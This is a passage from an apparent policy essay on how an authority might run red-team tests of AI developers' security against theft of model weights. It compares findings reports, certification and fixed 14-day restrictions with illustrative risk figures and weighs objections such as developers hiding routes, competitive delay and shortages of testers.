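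*Under certification*, much depends on whether the assessors find the account. If they read the access policy and interview the engineers but miss the script, the developer gets its certificate with the route still open. If they find the account, they refuse the certificate, because even CMMC's conditional status excludes gaps this serious. The refusal keeps cautious customers away but doesn't close the route, so a developer that could do without those customers for nine months could go on copying the files every night.

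*Under the combined design*, the second condition in the table applies. The test manager checks the logs and confirms the result within two days. The developer must then switch off the account within 14 days of the attack, and only 40 named employees may access the weights. Researchers lose their nightly copies, and some experiments stop. The developer may finish training its more capable model but must store it elsewhere. It still receives the full report and must write a plan for the lasting repair. It can ask for a retest as soon as it believes the route is closed.

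| | Findings only | Certification | Findings with fixed restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives | A full report | A certificate, or a refusal with reasons | A full report and a restriction |
| When it must close the route | On the date in its own plan | Before it can get the certificate | Within 14 days |
| Chance of theft by this route within nine months | 7.6% if it waits for the lasting repair | 7.6% if it does without the certificate, or if the assessors miss the route | 0.4% |
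| What it can't do in the meantime | No limits | Sell to customers who insist on a certificate | Give most staff access to the weights, or store a more capable model on the same systems |

The last row of percentages covers only the route that the testers found. Other routes may exist, and none of the three systems would close one that nobody knows about.

The combined design also has a practical problem that the other two don't. Suddenly switching off an important account with four weeks of the attack left may reveal the test to the defenders. The control team could present the change as routine maintenance. If that didn't work, the testers and defenders could spend the remaining weeks on a joint exercise. Closing a route to the weights seems worth losing some realism at the end of a test.

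### Objections from developers and from testers

Any restriction gives developers a reason to game the test, for instance by refusing to give the testers a useful account. A developer that might lose access to its own research files has a stronger reason to do so than a bank that receives no grade.

Restrictions could reduce the total risk even if they led developers to hide some routes from the testers. Over one year, the route in the example carries a risk of 7.6% if the developer repairs it in nine months, 0.4% if a restriction closes it in 14 days, and 10% if the developer hides it. Restrictions would therefore reduce the total risk unless they led developers to hide more than about 75% of such routes. But if developers already closed their routes within 30 days, the risk would be only 0.9%, and restrictions would increase it if they led developers to hide more than about 5%.

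As with grades for banks, the result depends on how quickly developers fix problems without being forced to, which nobody outside the companies knows. An authority could find out by running a first round of tests without imposing restrictions and recording how long each developer took to close the attack routes the testers found.

It could also choose the testers, the scope and the starting account itself, which would leave developers less room to cheat. It could reward honesty too. A developer that reported a route before the test would have to close it within the same 14 days but would face no other restriction. Minor findings should never lead to a restriction, so that developers have no reason to hide them.

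Delay is an equally serious objection. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow American developers and help competitors in countries such as China. A developer that stops for nine months might lose its lead.

However, a rival that steals the weights also catches up, and much faster than it would through its own research. How long the delay lasts also depends partly on the developer. The Indian Express reports, citing one unnamed person, that an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. If a developer can move that many people, a restriction would give it a reason to do so, and a nine-month repair might take three months.

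Every developer might fail at once. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level in RAND's scale that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't confirm it. If the report is right, testers with state-level skills would probably reach the model weights at both companies. An authority that restricted all the leading developers in the same month would come under strong pressure to drop the rules, as the US Defense Department dropped outside assessments for its suppliers.

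The authority could begin with attacks that a developer at SL3 should withstand and add harder ones over several years, on dates it announces in advance. The early tests would do little to show whether a developer could withstand attacks by states, the attackers that worry most people, but they would still identify the developers with the weakest security.

A short list of conditions could miss dangers that nobody foresaw. For example, a red team might find that it can secretly alter the weights but not copy them, which none of the three conditions covers. The authority would still receive that finding and could press for a quick repair. It could also have a general power to restrict developers in an emergency, but they would find that power harder to predict and would probably challenge it in court. Adding the new danger to the list before the next round of tests would avoid a dispute over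 rules that changed after the attack.

A shortage of testers could delay retests. CISA lost some of its red team staff in early 2025, and military red teams also struggle to keep enough people. Agencies tired of waiting for FedRAMP, the US approval scheme for cloud services, sometimes used services without approval, and developers under a long restriction might likewise look for ways around it. An authority would need to promise a retest within, say, two weeks of a request. The developer shouldn't be penalized for the shortage, so if the authority missed that date, it could let the developer store new models on the repaired systems again, though the old route should stay closed in any case.
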